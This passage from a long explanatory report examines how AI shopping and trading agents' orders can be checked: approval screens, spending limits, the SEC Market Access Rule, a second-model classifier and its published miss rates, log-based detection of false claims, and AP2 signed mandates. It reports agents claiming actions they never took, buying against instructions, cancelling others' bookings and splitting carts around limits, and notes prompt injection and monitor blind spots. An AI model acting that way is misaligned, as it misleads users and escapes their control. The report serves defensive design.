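Another group in Yan's study set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. As a result, they saw about 11 questions each instead of 18, but they blocked about 20 percentage points less of what the user hadn't requested. When the agent asked about the insurance and the lounge pass, 19 of 31 participants approved each one. The groups aren't perfectly comparable, because Yan recruited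 part of this group later than the others and its members saw a question only if their own rule called for one. Still, the result suggests that asking fewer questions doesn't automatically get better answers.

People can also miss the error when they put effort into checking. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw an agent's work by running tests and inspecting the results, but they did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, even though their success at finding defects varied widely. Something similar could happen with the oat milk. If the cart lists "oat milk × 2", rereading it won't reveal that each unit is a case of ten. The user has to open the product page, and nothing on the screen suggests doing so.

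### Fewer and better questions

Defenders of confirmation can reply that most of these failures come from asking badly. An agent should ask rarely, when a mistake would be serious, and show the few details that determine whether the order is right.

Hossain and colleagues provide the best support for the claim about details. They showed each of 80 volunteers 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. Each volunteer used one of four screens. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems fine to anyone who doesn't know where the contents came from.

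| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original words and a log of the agent's steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show what the action would do | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

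Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Arranging them better seems to have helped too, but with only 20 people per screen, the difference between the last two rows could be chance. Even on the best screen, volunteers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. They also faced a bad request half the time, which probably kept them more alert than a shopper who sees one bad order a month.

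A better display doesn't always help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. The tasks were questions to answer rather than actions to approve, which may explain some of the difference.

For the grocery order, a good screen could put the user's sentence, including "gluten-free", at the top, directly above "1 wheat loaf" and "20 cartons of oat milk". It could also give the total and the deadline for cancelling. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly suggests that requests show whether the user can undo an action. These facts have to come from the shop's cart and the original message, because a screen built from the agent's mistaken restatement would summarize the wrong order without revealing the mistake.

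The best screen in Hossain and colleagues' study took about twice as long to read as the simplest, so it is best saved for the orders that need it. To choose those orders, Shimizu and colleagues had a second model ask for confirmation only when the product information left the shopper's main concern unanswered, such as whether a shoe would fit. It issued 181 requests, compared with 657 for a policy of always asking, and caught every purchase based on missing or conflicting information. However, the researchers had planted those gaps themselves, and real product pages are messier. The second model also didn't consider whether a purchase was refundable, so it would not have asked for confirmation before booking a non-refundable room with a thorough description.

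The right number of questions also varies from person to person. Shimizu and colleagues found that 30 to 40 of a person's own judgments were enough to predict whether that person would let the agent buy without asking, with a median accuracy of 79%. But for the one participant who judged every case, what the software learned from judgments about clothes was of little use in predicting judgments about hotels.

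Asking fewer questions may reduce how many bad orders users see more than it helps users recognize them. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight methods for agents that operate computers. The choice of method affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than how well they corrected them. If that holds for shopping, a system should stop obvious errors itself and ask about decisions only the user can make. For example, if an agent tries to order twenty cartons of milk for a household that has never bought more than four, a limit can hold the order until someone changes the quantity, so no pop-up is needed. It is more useful to ask whether a gluten-free loaf is worth twice the price of an ordinary one.

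## Who or what can check an order besides the agent that wrote it?

A quantity limit, a second AI model or a second person can check an order independently of the agent that wrote it. A limit might hold an order for twenty cartons of milk, for example. A checker that finds a problem can block the order, hold it until someone decides, or send a warning while the order goes ahead, though a warning is little use if nobody can reverse the order.

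An independent checker needs facts that didn't come from the agent. In an example from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a customer wants a new delivery address for account 123, but the agent works from a mistyped support ticket and changes account 132. The company's database reports success because the request was valid. AAIF recommends a separate policy service that compares the proposed update with the change the user approved and rejects a mismatch. The service has to get the account number from the customer, though, because if it reads the same ticket as the agent, it will approve the change to account 132 too.

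### Fixed rules

A fixed rule compares details of the order, such as its price or supplier, with values that someone set in advance. It costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same result for the same order, and the agent can't change that result by arguing. The limits below are invented examples for the grocery order.

| Rule | Example | What it can stop | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
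| Price cap | No order over $50 | Twenty cartons of oat milk for $80 | A wheat loaf in place of a gluten-free one |
| Quantity cap | No more than six cartons of milk | Twenty cartons | Six cartons when the user wanted two |
| Approved suppliers | Two named grocery shops | An order to a fake shop | The wrong item from the right shop |
| Duplicate detection | Hold any order that matches one from the past day | The same cart sent twice | A repeat order with one item changed |
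| Rate limit | No more than three orders a day | An agent stuck in a loop | A single bad order |

Even a simple rule needs good data. If the quantity cap checks only the number in the tool call, an order for two cases of ten cartons counts as two and passes. To count cartons, the rule has to look up the pack size in the shop's catalogue.

Duplicate orders often occur when the connection drops before the shop's reply arrives, so the agent can't tell whether the shop received the order. If the agent sends it again, the user may get two deliveries. AAIF recommends using an idempotency key, a unique identifier that lets the shop recognize a retry as the same order. The agent must use the same key on every attempt, because the shop will treat a new key as a new order. It is safer still for the agent to ask the shop whether it has an order with that key before resending the order.

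A key doesn't help if the agent forgets that it has already ordered and starts again. A rule that compares the contents of recent orders would catch the duplicate, but it would also stop a user who wants the same bread two days in a row. It therefore makes sense for this rule to hold the order and ask the user, while a price cap can block an order outright.

### The rule for American brokers

American brokers already have to run checks like these on share orders. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule. The rule covers brokers that can trade directly on an exchange, including those that give their customers such access, according to the SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010).

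The rule's text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires controls designed to reject several kinds of order before they reach the market:

- Orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit
- Orders outside appropriate limits on price or size, either singly or over a short period
- Orders that appear to be duplicates
- Orders for securities that the customer is not allowed to trade

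An order limit needs to cover the combined orders placed over a short period, because an agent could split one oversized order into ten acceptable ones. All ten would pass a limit that applies only to single orders.

The broker must keep the financial limits under its direct and exclusive control, so a customer can't loosen them. It must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. These requirements make the check independent of the trader, conventional trading program or AI agent that wrote the order.

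The rule sets no numerical limits, so each broker chooses its own. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, lists common failings in its *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025). Some firms set limits that made no sense for their business, or excluded certain types of order from the checks. Others lacked procedures to make sure that temporary increases in a limit ended.

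FINRA also describes effective practices. When staff release an order that triggered a soft block, they should record why, and a supervisor should separately review their reasons. Firms should have a second source of reference prices in case the first fails, as it did when the Citigroup trader entered the $444 billion order.

A cap low enough to catch an order that is only 10% too large would also stop many orders that customers want. The Market Access Rule's financial limits are meant to protect brokers and markets from large losses, so they do little for a customer whose agent sells 50 shares of the wrong company.

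### What regulators have said about trading agents

In the same report, from December 2025, FINRA warned that AI agents might act beyond what a user intended or authorized. It suggested that firms consider how to restrict and track agents' actions and where to involve a person. FINRA followed this with a post on January 27, 2026, according to Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026). The post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI* by FINRA executive Greg Ruppert, lists trade execution agents among the types that brokers were beginning to explore. It adds no requirements and reminds firms that the existing rules still apply.

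The SEC has taken the same position on firms' use of generative AI, according to Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025). A broker covered by the Market Access Rule should therefore have to run an agent's order through the same limits as any other order.

It is less clear what else a broker owes a customer who brings their own agent. Robinhood, an American brokerage app, began allowing this in late May 2026. The Information reports that these agents can trade a set amount of money in a separate account without anyone approving each trade, and that customers had opened more than 70,000 such accounts by early July. The separate account puts a fixed limit on the size of a mistake, since the agent can trade only with the money the customer put there, but it does not detect mistakes.

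Members of Congress led by Foster and Sherman (2026) asked the SEC in a June letter whether it had required or recommended order-size limits, trade approvals and transaction logs for AI trading agents. They also asked whether a customer's choice to use an outside agent reduces the broker's duties. They requested answers by July 31, but *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) found no public reply as of August 13.

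The same blog reports that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said in May that regulated firms remain responsible for the tools they deploy. That principle is clear when a broker supplies the agent, but when the customer connects an agent from another company, it's debatable who deployed it. *SEC Official Tells Advisers Not To Wait For AI Guidance* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that the director of the SEC's Investment Management Division told investment advisers in October not to wait for guidance on AI, which might come too late.

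### A second model

A second language model can read the user's words, so it can look for errors that limits on price and quantity don't cover. The best-documented example is the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, the automated check that refused dangerous commands far more often than Anthropic's paid testers did. It checks a coding agent's actions rather than purchases, but anyone building a checker for orders would face the same design choices.

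The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action. It also removes the results of earlier tool calls because an attacker may have hidden instructions in them. When Anthropic left both in, the classifier got worse at spotting actions the user hadn't authorized. When the classifier received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

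The classifier is instructed to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. A question such as "can we fix this?" doesn't count as permission to fix it. Under that rule, Andrew's question about moving up the gym waitlist would not have authorized the agent to cancel a stranger's place. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the computing job with the most similar name. The classifier should block this because the job might belong to someone else.

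The check has two stages. The first is quick, gives a yes or no, and leans towards blocking. The second is slower, reasons about whatever the first flagged, and can let it through. Anthropic published error rates for both.

| Test | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless call blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Bad action missed | 6.6% | 17% |
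| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Bad action missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the needless blocks but more than doubles the misses. The best balance for a shop depends on the order. It could use both stages for groceries but only the first for a non-refundable flight, where a needless question is a much smaller problem than a wrong ticket.

The 17% is the most relevant figure for altered intent, but it comes from only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the change's history. Someone who asks an agent to "sort out my Friday flight" could similarly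 lose a non-refundable ticket if the agent reads the request too broadly and the checker accepts that reading.

An outside test of auto mode had much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes 128 scenarios based on four maintenance jobs, such as cancelling a computing job or restarting a service. The prompts varied in how specific they were and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked (81%). It also blocked about 20% of the harmless actions.

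Part of this is because auto mode, to save time, allows some actions without consulting the classifier, including edits to files inside the user's project. BestHub's figures imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions went through this way. The miss rate for actions that did reach the classifier was still 70%. Claude Opus labelled the actions, with some human verification, and a stricter view of what a vague prompt permits would raise the miss rate. The two tests also used different cases, since Anthropic's came from real sessions in which an employee refused an action or someone flagged it later. Many shopping requests are vague, so a developer shouldn't assume that the 17% would carry over to orders.

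Giving the checker more information seems to help. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with artificial cases, and Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's cases fell from 12% to 7%. For an order, the equivalent context would be the pack size, ingredients and refund terms. The checker should get these from the shop, because an item number in a tool call doesn't show whether a loaf contains wheat.

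When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user what to do. If no user is available, it ends the task. Letting the agent try again keeps a needless block from ruining a long job, but an agent that can't send a $60 cart might try two $30 carts, so the classifier still needs to be backed by a fixed limit on total spending.

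The check costs a small amount of extra computing for each tool call it reviews. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

### Comparing the agent's claims with the log

Sometimes an agent reports an action it never took. For example, it might tell the user "I've added the oat milk" without having sent the tool call, so the oat milk is missing from the delivery. A checker can find this by comparing the agent's messages with the log of its tool calls, as long as the log comes from the software that ran the calls and not from the agent.

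In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification*, Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde (2026) tested this in a simulated shop with 10,000 products. They ran 160 trials with each of eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played a customer with a hidden list of products to buy. The shop's software saved every tool call and its result, and the checker replayed the successful calls in sequence to reconstruct the cart after each change.

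A language model then picked out each concrete claim in the agent's messages, and the checker tested it in one of three ways:

- *Actions*: it looked for a matching call in the log. A claim with no matching call was a "phantom action".
- *Numbers*: it compared prices, stock levels and totals with the catalogue and the reconstructed cart.
- *Descriptions*: it had a language model compare the claim with the product's catalogue entry.

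The rate of phantom actions ranged from 5.0% to 15.8% across the eight agents. Wrong numbers were rarer, at 1.1% to 4.5%. For descriptions, two agents had error rates of about 24% and 25%, while the other six were between 5% and 6.3%. Calling a wheat loaf gluten-free would be a description error, and the user could easily believe it. The models tested were fairly small, and leading models may make fewer false claims.

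These checks ran after each trial, so they scored the agents and didn't stop any orders. A shop could run most of them before submission, because the log, cart and catalogue all exist by then. For example, it could hold an order if the agent has told the user about an item that isn't in the cart.

Some of the study's other findings depended on the customer's hidden list of exact products and quantities. One agent, Qwen3.5 35B, found more of the products the customer wanted than any other agent, but also added some the customer didn't want. The checker could detect this only because it had the list. A real shop has only the customer's message, which somebody or something has to interpret. Replaying the log is therefore a strong check on false reports and some execution errors, but a weak check on whether the order matches what the customer wanted.

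The parts that relied on a model's judgment are also less certain. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde had a second model, GPT-5.4, rescore 300 trials. Its scores correlated with Claude's at 0.92 on whether the agent had made the right tool calls, but at only 0.49 on the agent's clarifying questions. Nobody compared either model's scores with human ratings, so even the 0.92 correlation could partly reflect shared mistakes.

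### A second person

Hospitals have long used a second person as a checker, and many require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine before one of them gives it. In an independent double-check, the second nurse works out the dose from the prescription without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by asking, "This is 5 milligrams, right?"

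For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 doses. Only 36 of these (1%) got an independent check, while 92.5% got a primed check and the rest got an incomplete check or none. Among the doses that required a double-check, they found no significant link between double-checking and fewer errors.

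That is fairly strong evidence against making primed checks routine, but it shows almost nothing about independent checks, because 36 cases are too few. Errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it. The nurses may have paid more attention because they had a reason to check, though the doses and nurses may also have differed in other ways. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average.

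A small randomized trial gives more support to double-checking. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors*, Douglass, Elder and colleagues (2018) had 43 pairs of nurses treat a simulated patient and planted two errors. Everyone in the double-check group noticed a wrong vial, compared with 54% in the single-check group. A dose that was wrong for the patient's weight was noticed by 33% of the double-check group and 9% of the single-check group. The size of the benefit is very uncertain because the trial included so few nurses.

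A checker can find the wrong vial by reading the label, but has to redo the calculation to find the wrong dose. Two-thirds of the double-check group still missed the wrong dose. The case of oat milk is like the dose, because the second person has to work out the number of cartons.

Most approval screens for agents' orders prime the reviewer by showing a finished cart and asking whether it looks right. The check would be independent if a second person read the user's original message and wrote their own list before seeing the agent's, and software then compared the two. This could catch changes to what the user asked for, because someone who reads "gluten-free" in the message will probably list it as a requirement. It takes nearly as much work as doing the shopping twice, so it isn't worthwhile for a loaf of bread, but it could be for a large trade or a new medicine. Physicians' review of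 AI prescription renewals in Utah also relies on a second person.

A second person can hold an order for as long as the decision takes, and can phone the user to ask what they meant. But during the delay, a share price may move or a patient may run out of tablets.

### How much does another checker add?

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of wrong orders. If their misses are independent, only 1% of wrong orders (10% × 10%) get past both, so adding the second checker cuts undetected errors by 90%.

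Misses are rarely independent, because some errors are hard for everyone. The overlap can be expressed as a correlation, written ρ, which is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when both checkers always miss the same orders. If each checker misses a share p of the errors, then

chance that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With p at 10%, p² is 0.01 and p × (1 − p) is 0.09. A correlation of 0.5 therefore gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. Out of 1,000 wrong orders, 55 get past both checkers, compared with 10 at a correlation of 0. The second checker catches less than half of the 100 wrong orders that the first one missed. At a correlation of 1, it catches none of them.

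Two checkers' misses can be correlated even if the checkers never communicate. Suppose 50 of 100 wrong orders are so obvious that both checkers always catch them, and each checker misses 20% of the other 50. Each then misses 10 of the 100, as before. Even if their misses on the hard orders are independent, two orders (20% × 20% of 50) will get past both checkers, twice as many as multiplying their overall miss rates would suggest (10% × 10% of 100). If the screen doesn't show enough to judge the hard orders, both checkers will miss all 50.

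A second checker needs to be good at catching bad actions, as well as make different mistakes from the first. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 dangerous commands, the classifier missed 116 and the testers missed 910. The published counts imply that both missed 110, compared with about 100 if their misses had been independent, which is a correlation of only about 0.09. Yet adding the testers to the classifier would have caught just six more commands, because the testers approved almost everything.

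Two language models are likely to share more errors than a model and a person. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. Models with the same developer or design had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models' errors were highly correlated even across developers.

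That 60% measures how often two wrong answers match, not how often both models are wrong, so it isn't the ρ in the formula. It matters most if two models each turn the user's message into a shopping list and software compares the lists. The system can hold the order when the lists differ, but the order goes through if both models make the same mistake. If both models misread the same 5.5% of messages, and their misreadings matched 60% of the time, 3.3% of orders would go through with an undetected error.

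Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a related problem with models as judges. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models improved. Both studies tested models that are now old, and they used test questions instead of orders, so the exact figures may not apply to current shopping agents.

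A model from another developer is probably a better checker than a second copy of the agent's own model, but giving the checker different information may help more. If a user asks for wheat-free bread and the agent orders a wheat loaf, a much simpler checker that has the user's message and the shop's ingredient list could catch the mistake, even if two advanced models would approve the order because they saw only the agent's restatement of the request.

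## How can a purchase be tied to limits the user has signed?

A shop can check an order against its own catalogue and the customer's card, but usually not against the customer's instructions to the agent, because it never sees them. Luitel (2026) gives an example in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. When the user disputes the charge, the shop can show that the order came through the user's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task.

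A $30 price cap would not have stopped the purchase, because the shirt cost no more than that. The shop needed to know that this task didn't include buying anything.

### Why permission to log in isn't enough

Many websites let an application act for a user through OAuth, a standard for granting access without sharing a password. The user approves the connection once, and the application receives an access token, a piece of data it presents whenever it uses the account. The token shows that the user approved the application, perhaps weeks ago. A token that covers checkout does so for every later task, including one where the user only wants to browse. Luitel explains that the restriction to browsing stays with the agent's provider, so if the agent places an order, the shop sees a valid token and fills it.

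A token that allowed searching but not buying would have stopped the shirt order. But the next task might be to buy one loaf of gluten-free bread tonight from a particular shop, and a permission the user granted weeks earlier can't contain those details. The user can put them in a mandate, which they sign for that one task and the agent has to show to the shop.

### The five roles in AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open set of rules that Google announced in September 2025, is probably the most detailed public design for mandates. Version 0.2, from April 2026, added support for purchases that an agent completes while the user is away. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work among five roles, though one company can fill several.

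| Role | Job | Can a language model run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds products, builds the cart and makes the purchase | Yes, and AP2 expects it to |
| Trusted surface | Shows the user what they are authorizing and collects their consent | No |
| Credential provider, such as a digital wallet | Releases payment details for an approved purchase | Yes, except for its checks |
| Merchant | Supplies the cart, vouches for its prices and checks that the agent may buy it | Yes, except for its checks |
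| Merchant payment processor | Takes the payment and checks that it belongs to this cart | Yes, except for its checks |

The last column contains AP2's two most important rules. A language model may not run the trusted surface, the screen where the user approves a mandate. Whoever verifies a mandate must use deterministic code, meaning ordinary software that always gives the same answer for the same input. A shop can use a chatbot to talk to agents, but not to decide whether a mandate is valid.

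AP2's designers made these rules because they assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text hidden in, say, a product page takes control of an agent. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* therefore treats every agent as a possible attacker, including the user's own. A hijacked agent might get a shop's chatbot to accept a false claim that the user approved ten shirts, but it can't make a program accept a signature that doesn't match. It also can't show the user one cart while collecting a signature for another, because it doesn't control the screen.

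### Mandates, hashes and receipts

A signer makes a digital signature by combining a document with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed that exact document, because changing even one character makes the signature invalid.

AP2 has two types of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the agent sends it to the shop. A payment mandate covers the amount, the recipient and the card, and goes to the credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network. Either type can be open or closed. An open mandate sets conditions for a cart that doesn't exist yet, while a closed mandate authorizes one finished cart. (Descriptions of the earlier version, such as PayPal's, call the user's advance conditions an "intent mandate" and the approved cart a "cart mandate".)

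A hash ties the payment to the cart. When the cart is ready, the shop signs it, and software computes the hash, a short code, from the signed cart. Both closed mandates contain this code. If anyone changes an item or a price, the new cart's hash no longer matches the one in the mandates. An attacker who steals a signed authorization to pay for groceries therefore can't use it to buy something else at the same price.

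After checking a mandate, the shop accepts or rejects it in a signed checkout receipt, and the payment processor returns a payment receipt. Each receipt contains the hash of the corresponding mandate. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts show which cart or limits the user approved, what the shop offered and how each company responded.

### A purchase with the user present

Take the user who asked for a gluten-free loaf and two cartons of oat milk. Suppose the right loaf costs $8 and each carton costs $4, and the user is waiting with their phone. The order would go through these steps:

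1. The agent builds a $16 cart, and the shop signs it.
2. The agent drafts a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate, both with the cart's hash, and passes them to the trusted surface.
3. The trusted surface shows the user the items, price and card. The user approves with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which verifies it and issues a payment token.
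5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the shop, which checks that the hash matches the current cart.
6. The payment processor checks that the payment belongs to the same cart and takes the money.
7. The shop and the processor issue their receipts.

To the user, this looks much like approving a purchase in ChatGPT Wallet, except that the shop receives proof of which cart the user approved. If the agent swaps in another brand of oat milk at the same price, the hash changes, so the shop must refuse the order until the user approves the new cart.

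The signature may not come from the user's own key. AP2's *Agent Authorization* allows two arrangements. In one, the trusted surface signs with a credential that an outside issuer, such as a bank, has given the user. In the other, the company that provides the agent shows the approval screen and signs with a company key. The second is simpler to set up, but the shop has to trust that the company asked the user and kept the agent from accessing the key.

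### A purchase with the user absent

Now suppose the user sends the same request at midnight and goes to bed. There is no cart to sign yet, so the user has to sign limits instead. AP2 requires the agent to repeat back what it thinks the user wants it to buy, and the user to approve this before leaving. The limits below are invented, but they all use types of constraint that AP2 defines:

- *Shop*: one named grocery shop
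- *Bread*: one loaf, from a list of two acceptable item numbers
- *Oat milk*: two units of one item number, which is a single carton
- *Price*: no more than $50 in total

The trusted surface signs these as open mandates. They include the agent's public key, so a thief who copied them could not use them without the agent's secret key. They also expire, and AP2 recommends keeping their lifetime as short as the task allows. The sample mandates in its documentation last one hour.

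During the night, the agent builds a cart and the shop signs it. The agent then signs closed mandates with its own key and sends them with the open ones. The credential provider checks the payment against the price limit and the permitted shop. If the payment passes, the shop checks the cart against the list of items.

| Cart | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One gluten-free loaf at $8 and two cartons of oat milk at $4 each | $16 | Passes |
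| One gluten-free loaf at $8 and two cases of ten cartons at $40 each | $88 | The credential provider refuses it because it exceeds $50 |
| One wheat loaf at $4 and two cartons of oat milk at $4 each | $12 | Passes, although the user asked for gluten-free bread |

The second cart is an execution error, which AP2 can catch through either the item list or the price limit. Even with a price limit of $100, the shop would refuse the cases because their item number isn't on the list. If the agent had listed the case's number by mistake, only the price limit would stop the purchase.

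The item test also rejects extra items. The shop's software matches each unit in the cart to a line on the user's list, and the cart passes only if the number of matched units equals both the number required and the number in the cart. The first cart passes because all three numbers are three. If the agent adds a $3 chocolate bar, there are still three matches but four units in the cart, so the shop refuses it even though the total is only $19. When one product is acceptable for several lines, the software has to find the best way to assign the units. AP2's documentation suggests a standard calculation for this called maximum flow.

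For regular orders, a user can sign a payment mandate that the agent may reuse within a set frequency, maximum number of uses and total budget. With a weekly frequency and a $200 budget, four orders of $45 would use $180. The credential provider would refuse a fifth, because it would bring the total to $225.

A shop that can't evaluate one of the limits has to treat it as failed and return an error. The system can then bring the user back to approve the finished cart, so the user is present for the purchase. The shop can also require this approval if it isn't sure what the user wants, for example because the request didn't name a specific product.

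### The agent still drafts the limits

The third cart passes because the agent weakened "gluten-free" to a preference when it drafted the limits, so it listed a wheat loaf as acceptable, and the user approved that list.

An open mandate is essentially the agent's restatement of the user's request, signed by the user. AP2 checks the order very strictly against that restatement, so it protects well against execution errors. But AP2 does not cover how the agent turns the user's words into limits. Those limits can differ from what the user intended, and the only defence is for the user to catch the difference on one approval screen, which has all the weaknesses of confirmations.

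That screen may not show enough detail. AP2 describes each acceptable item by its number and title, so the user might see "Country Loaf" with no mention of wheat. The trusted surface guarantees that the screen shows what the agent drafted, but it can't check whether the draft is right.

AP2's FAQ presents signed proof of intent as the answer to purchases that result from an agent's "hallucination". That seems too strong if the agent made its mistake while drafting the mandate. AP2's security notes make a more modest claim that is easier to defend, which is that a misled agent may choose badly but the limits cap the damage. In the wheat loaf example, the user could lose up to $50 and receive bread they can't eat.

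Developers can add new types of constraint to AP2 if they define how to test them, so a grocery shop could help by supporting one that requires items to be labelled gluten-free in its catalogue. A shop that didn't recognize the constraint would have to treat the test as failed, which is the safe outcome. But the agent would still have to include the constraint in the mandate, and the agent in this example treated it as optional.

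None of the constraints in version 0.2 covers refunds or cancellation. A sample cart in the documentation mentions 30-day returns, but the user has no standard way to sign a limit such as "only if I can send it back". Such a limit would be useful for orders that are hard to reverse, and it should be fairly easy to test because shops already know their return policies.

American Express has published a similar design, Intent Intelligence, in which the customer approves details such as the shop and the maximum budget before the agent buys. Some instructions are too vague for any signed limit. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that the company's planned protection against agent errors may not cover a purchase if the customer's intent was expressed in subjective terms, such as "best" or "really nice". The grocery instruction includes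 a similar phrase, "Keep it cheap". An agent can turn it into a price limit, but the number will be the agent's guess unless the user corrects it.

### Where a mandate has no effect

A mandate restricts an agent only where someone requires it. In the shirt example, the user would not have signed a mandate, so a shop that required one would have refused the order. But a shop that still accepted an ordinary login and a saved card would have sold the shirt.

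Universal Commerce Protocol (2026), a checkout standard that works with AP2, closes part of this gap. Once a shop and an agent's platform have agreed to use mandates for a session, the standard forbids either from switching back to an unprotected checkout. This prevents an agent from dropping the mandate halfway through, but it doesn't require any shop to adopt mandates.

An old mandate that hasn't expired could also let a mistaken purchase through. Suppose the user signed one last week that lets the agent spend up to $50 at a clothes shop. The agent must choose which mandate fits a cart, and AP2 doesn't specify how. If the agent misunderstood the shirt request, it could present last week's mandate, and every test would pass. A short expiry time makes this less likely.

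AP2's protection against duplicate orders has a similar weakness. An agent must not use the same open mandate for a second cart unless it has a receipt rejecting the first. Developers can enforce this by putting deterministic code in front of the agent's signing key. Credential providers and card networks may also refuse overlapping requests, but AP2 does not require them to. This protection relies too much on the agent's side, given that AP2 treats the agent as a possible attacker.

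AP2 also covers only payments, so it would not have stopped Heyneman's agent from promising a sponsorship by text message, or Andrew's agent from cancelling a stranger's gym booking. AP2's developers suggest that other kinds of authorization could use the same model later. The gym's booking software would be a good candidate.

### What Verifiable Intent adds

A bank deciding whether to approve a payment may not want to rely on the records of the company that built the agent. Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google and released in March 2026, is a format for evidence that a bank, card network or shop can verify independently. Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry association best known for passkeys, says AP2 defines and communicates the user's consent and Verifiable Intent proves it. The two overlap a good deal, since both use signed mandates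 and cart hashes, but Verifiable Intent can also work with payment systems that don't use AP2.

The evidence forms a chain of signatures, as Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026) sets out.

| Layer | Who signs it | What it contains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credential provider | The user's identity and card, tied to a key on the user's device | About a year |
| 2 | User | The final purchase, or limits for the agent | About 15 minutes for a final purchase; from 24 hours to 30 days for limits |
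| 3 | Agent | The final purchase, when the agent acts alone | About 5 minutes |

Each layer names the key that must sign the next one, so a verifier can trace the agent's purchase back to a specific user and card. The agent's layer has two parts, one for the card network and one for the shop, and each company sees only the information it needs. For instance, the shop doesn't have to learn how much more the user was willing to pay.

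The 30-day maximum suits an agent that waits for a price to drop. But if a limit is badly drafted, the agent has up to a month to place a wrong order, compared with an hour under AP2's sample mandates.

Verifiable Intent has the same difficulty with meaning. Software can enforce limits on the amount, recipient and shop, but the product's name, brand, colour and size are included only for information. Yet *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026), in which Mastercard's chief digital officer introduces the system, lists buying an item "in the right size" among the things people might ask an agent to do. The user can enforce a size indirectly if the shop gives each size its own item number and the mandate lists the right one. For a request such as "something warm for my father", the mandate can't list an item number until the agent has interpreted it.

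### How finished are these standards?

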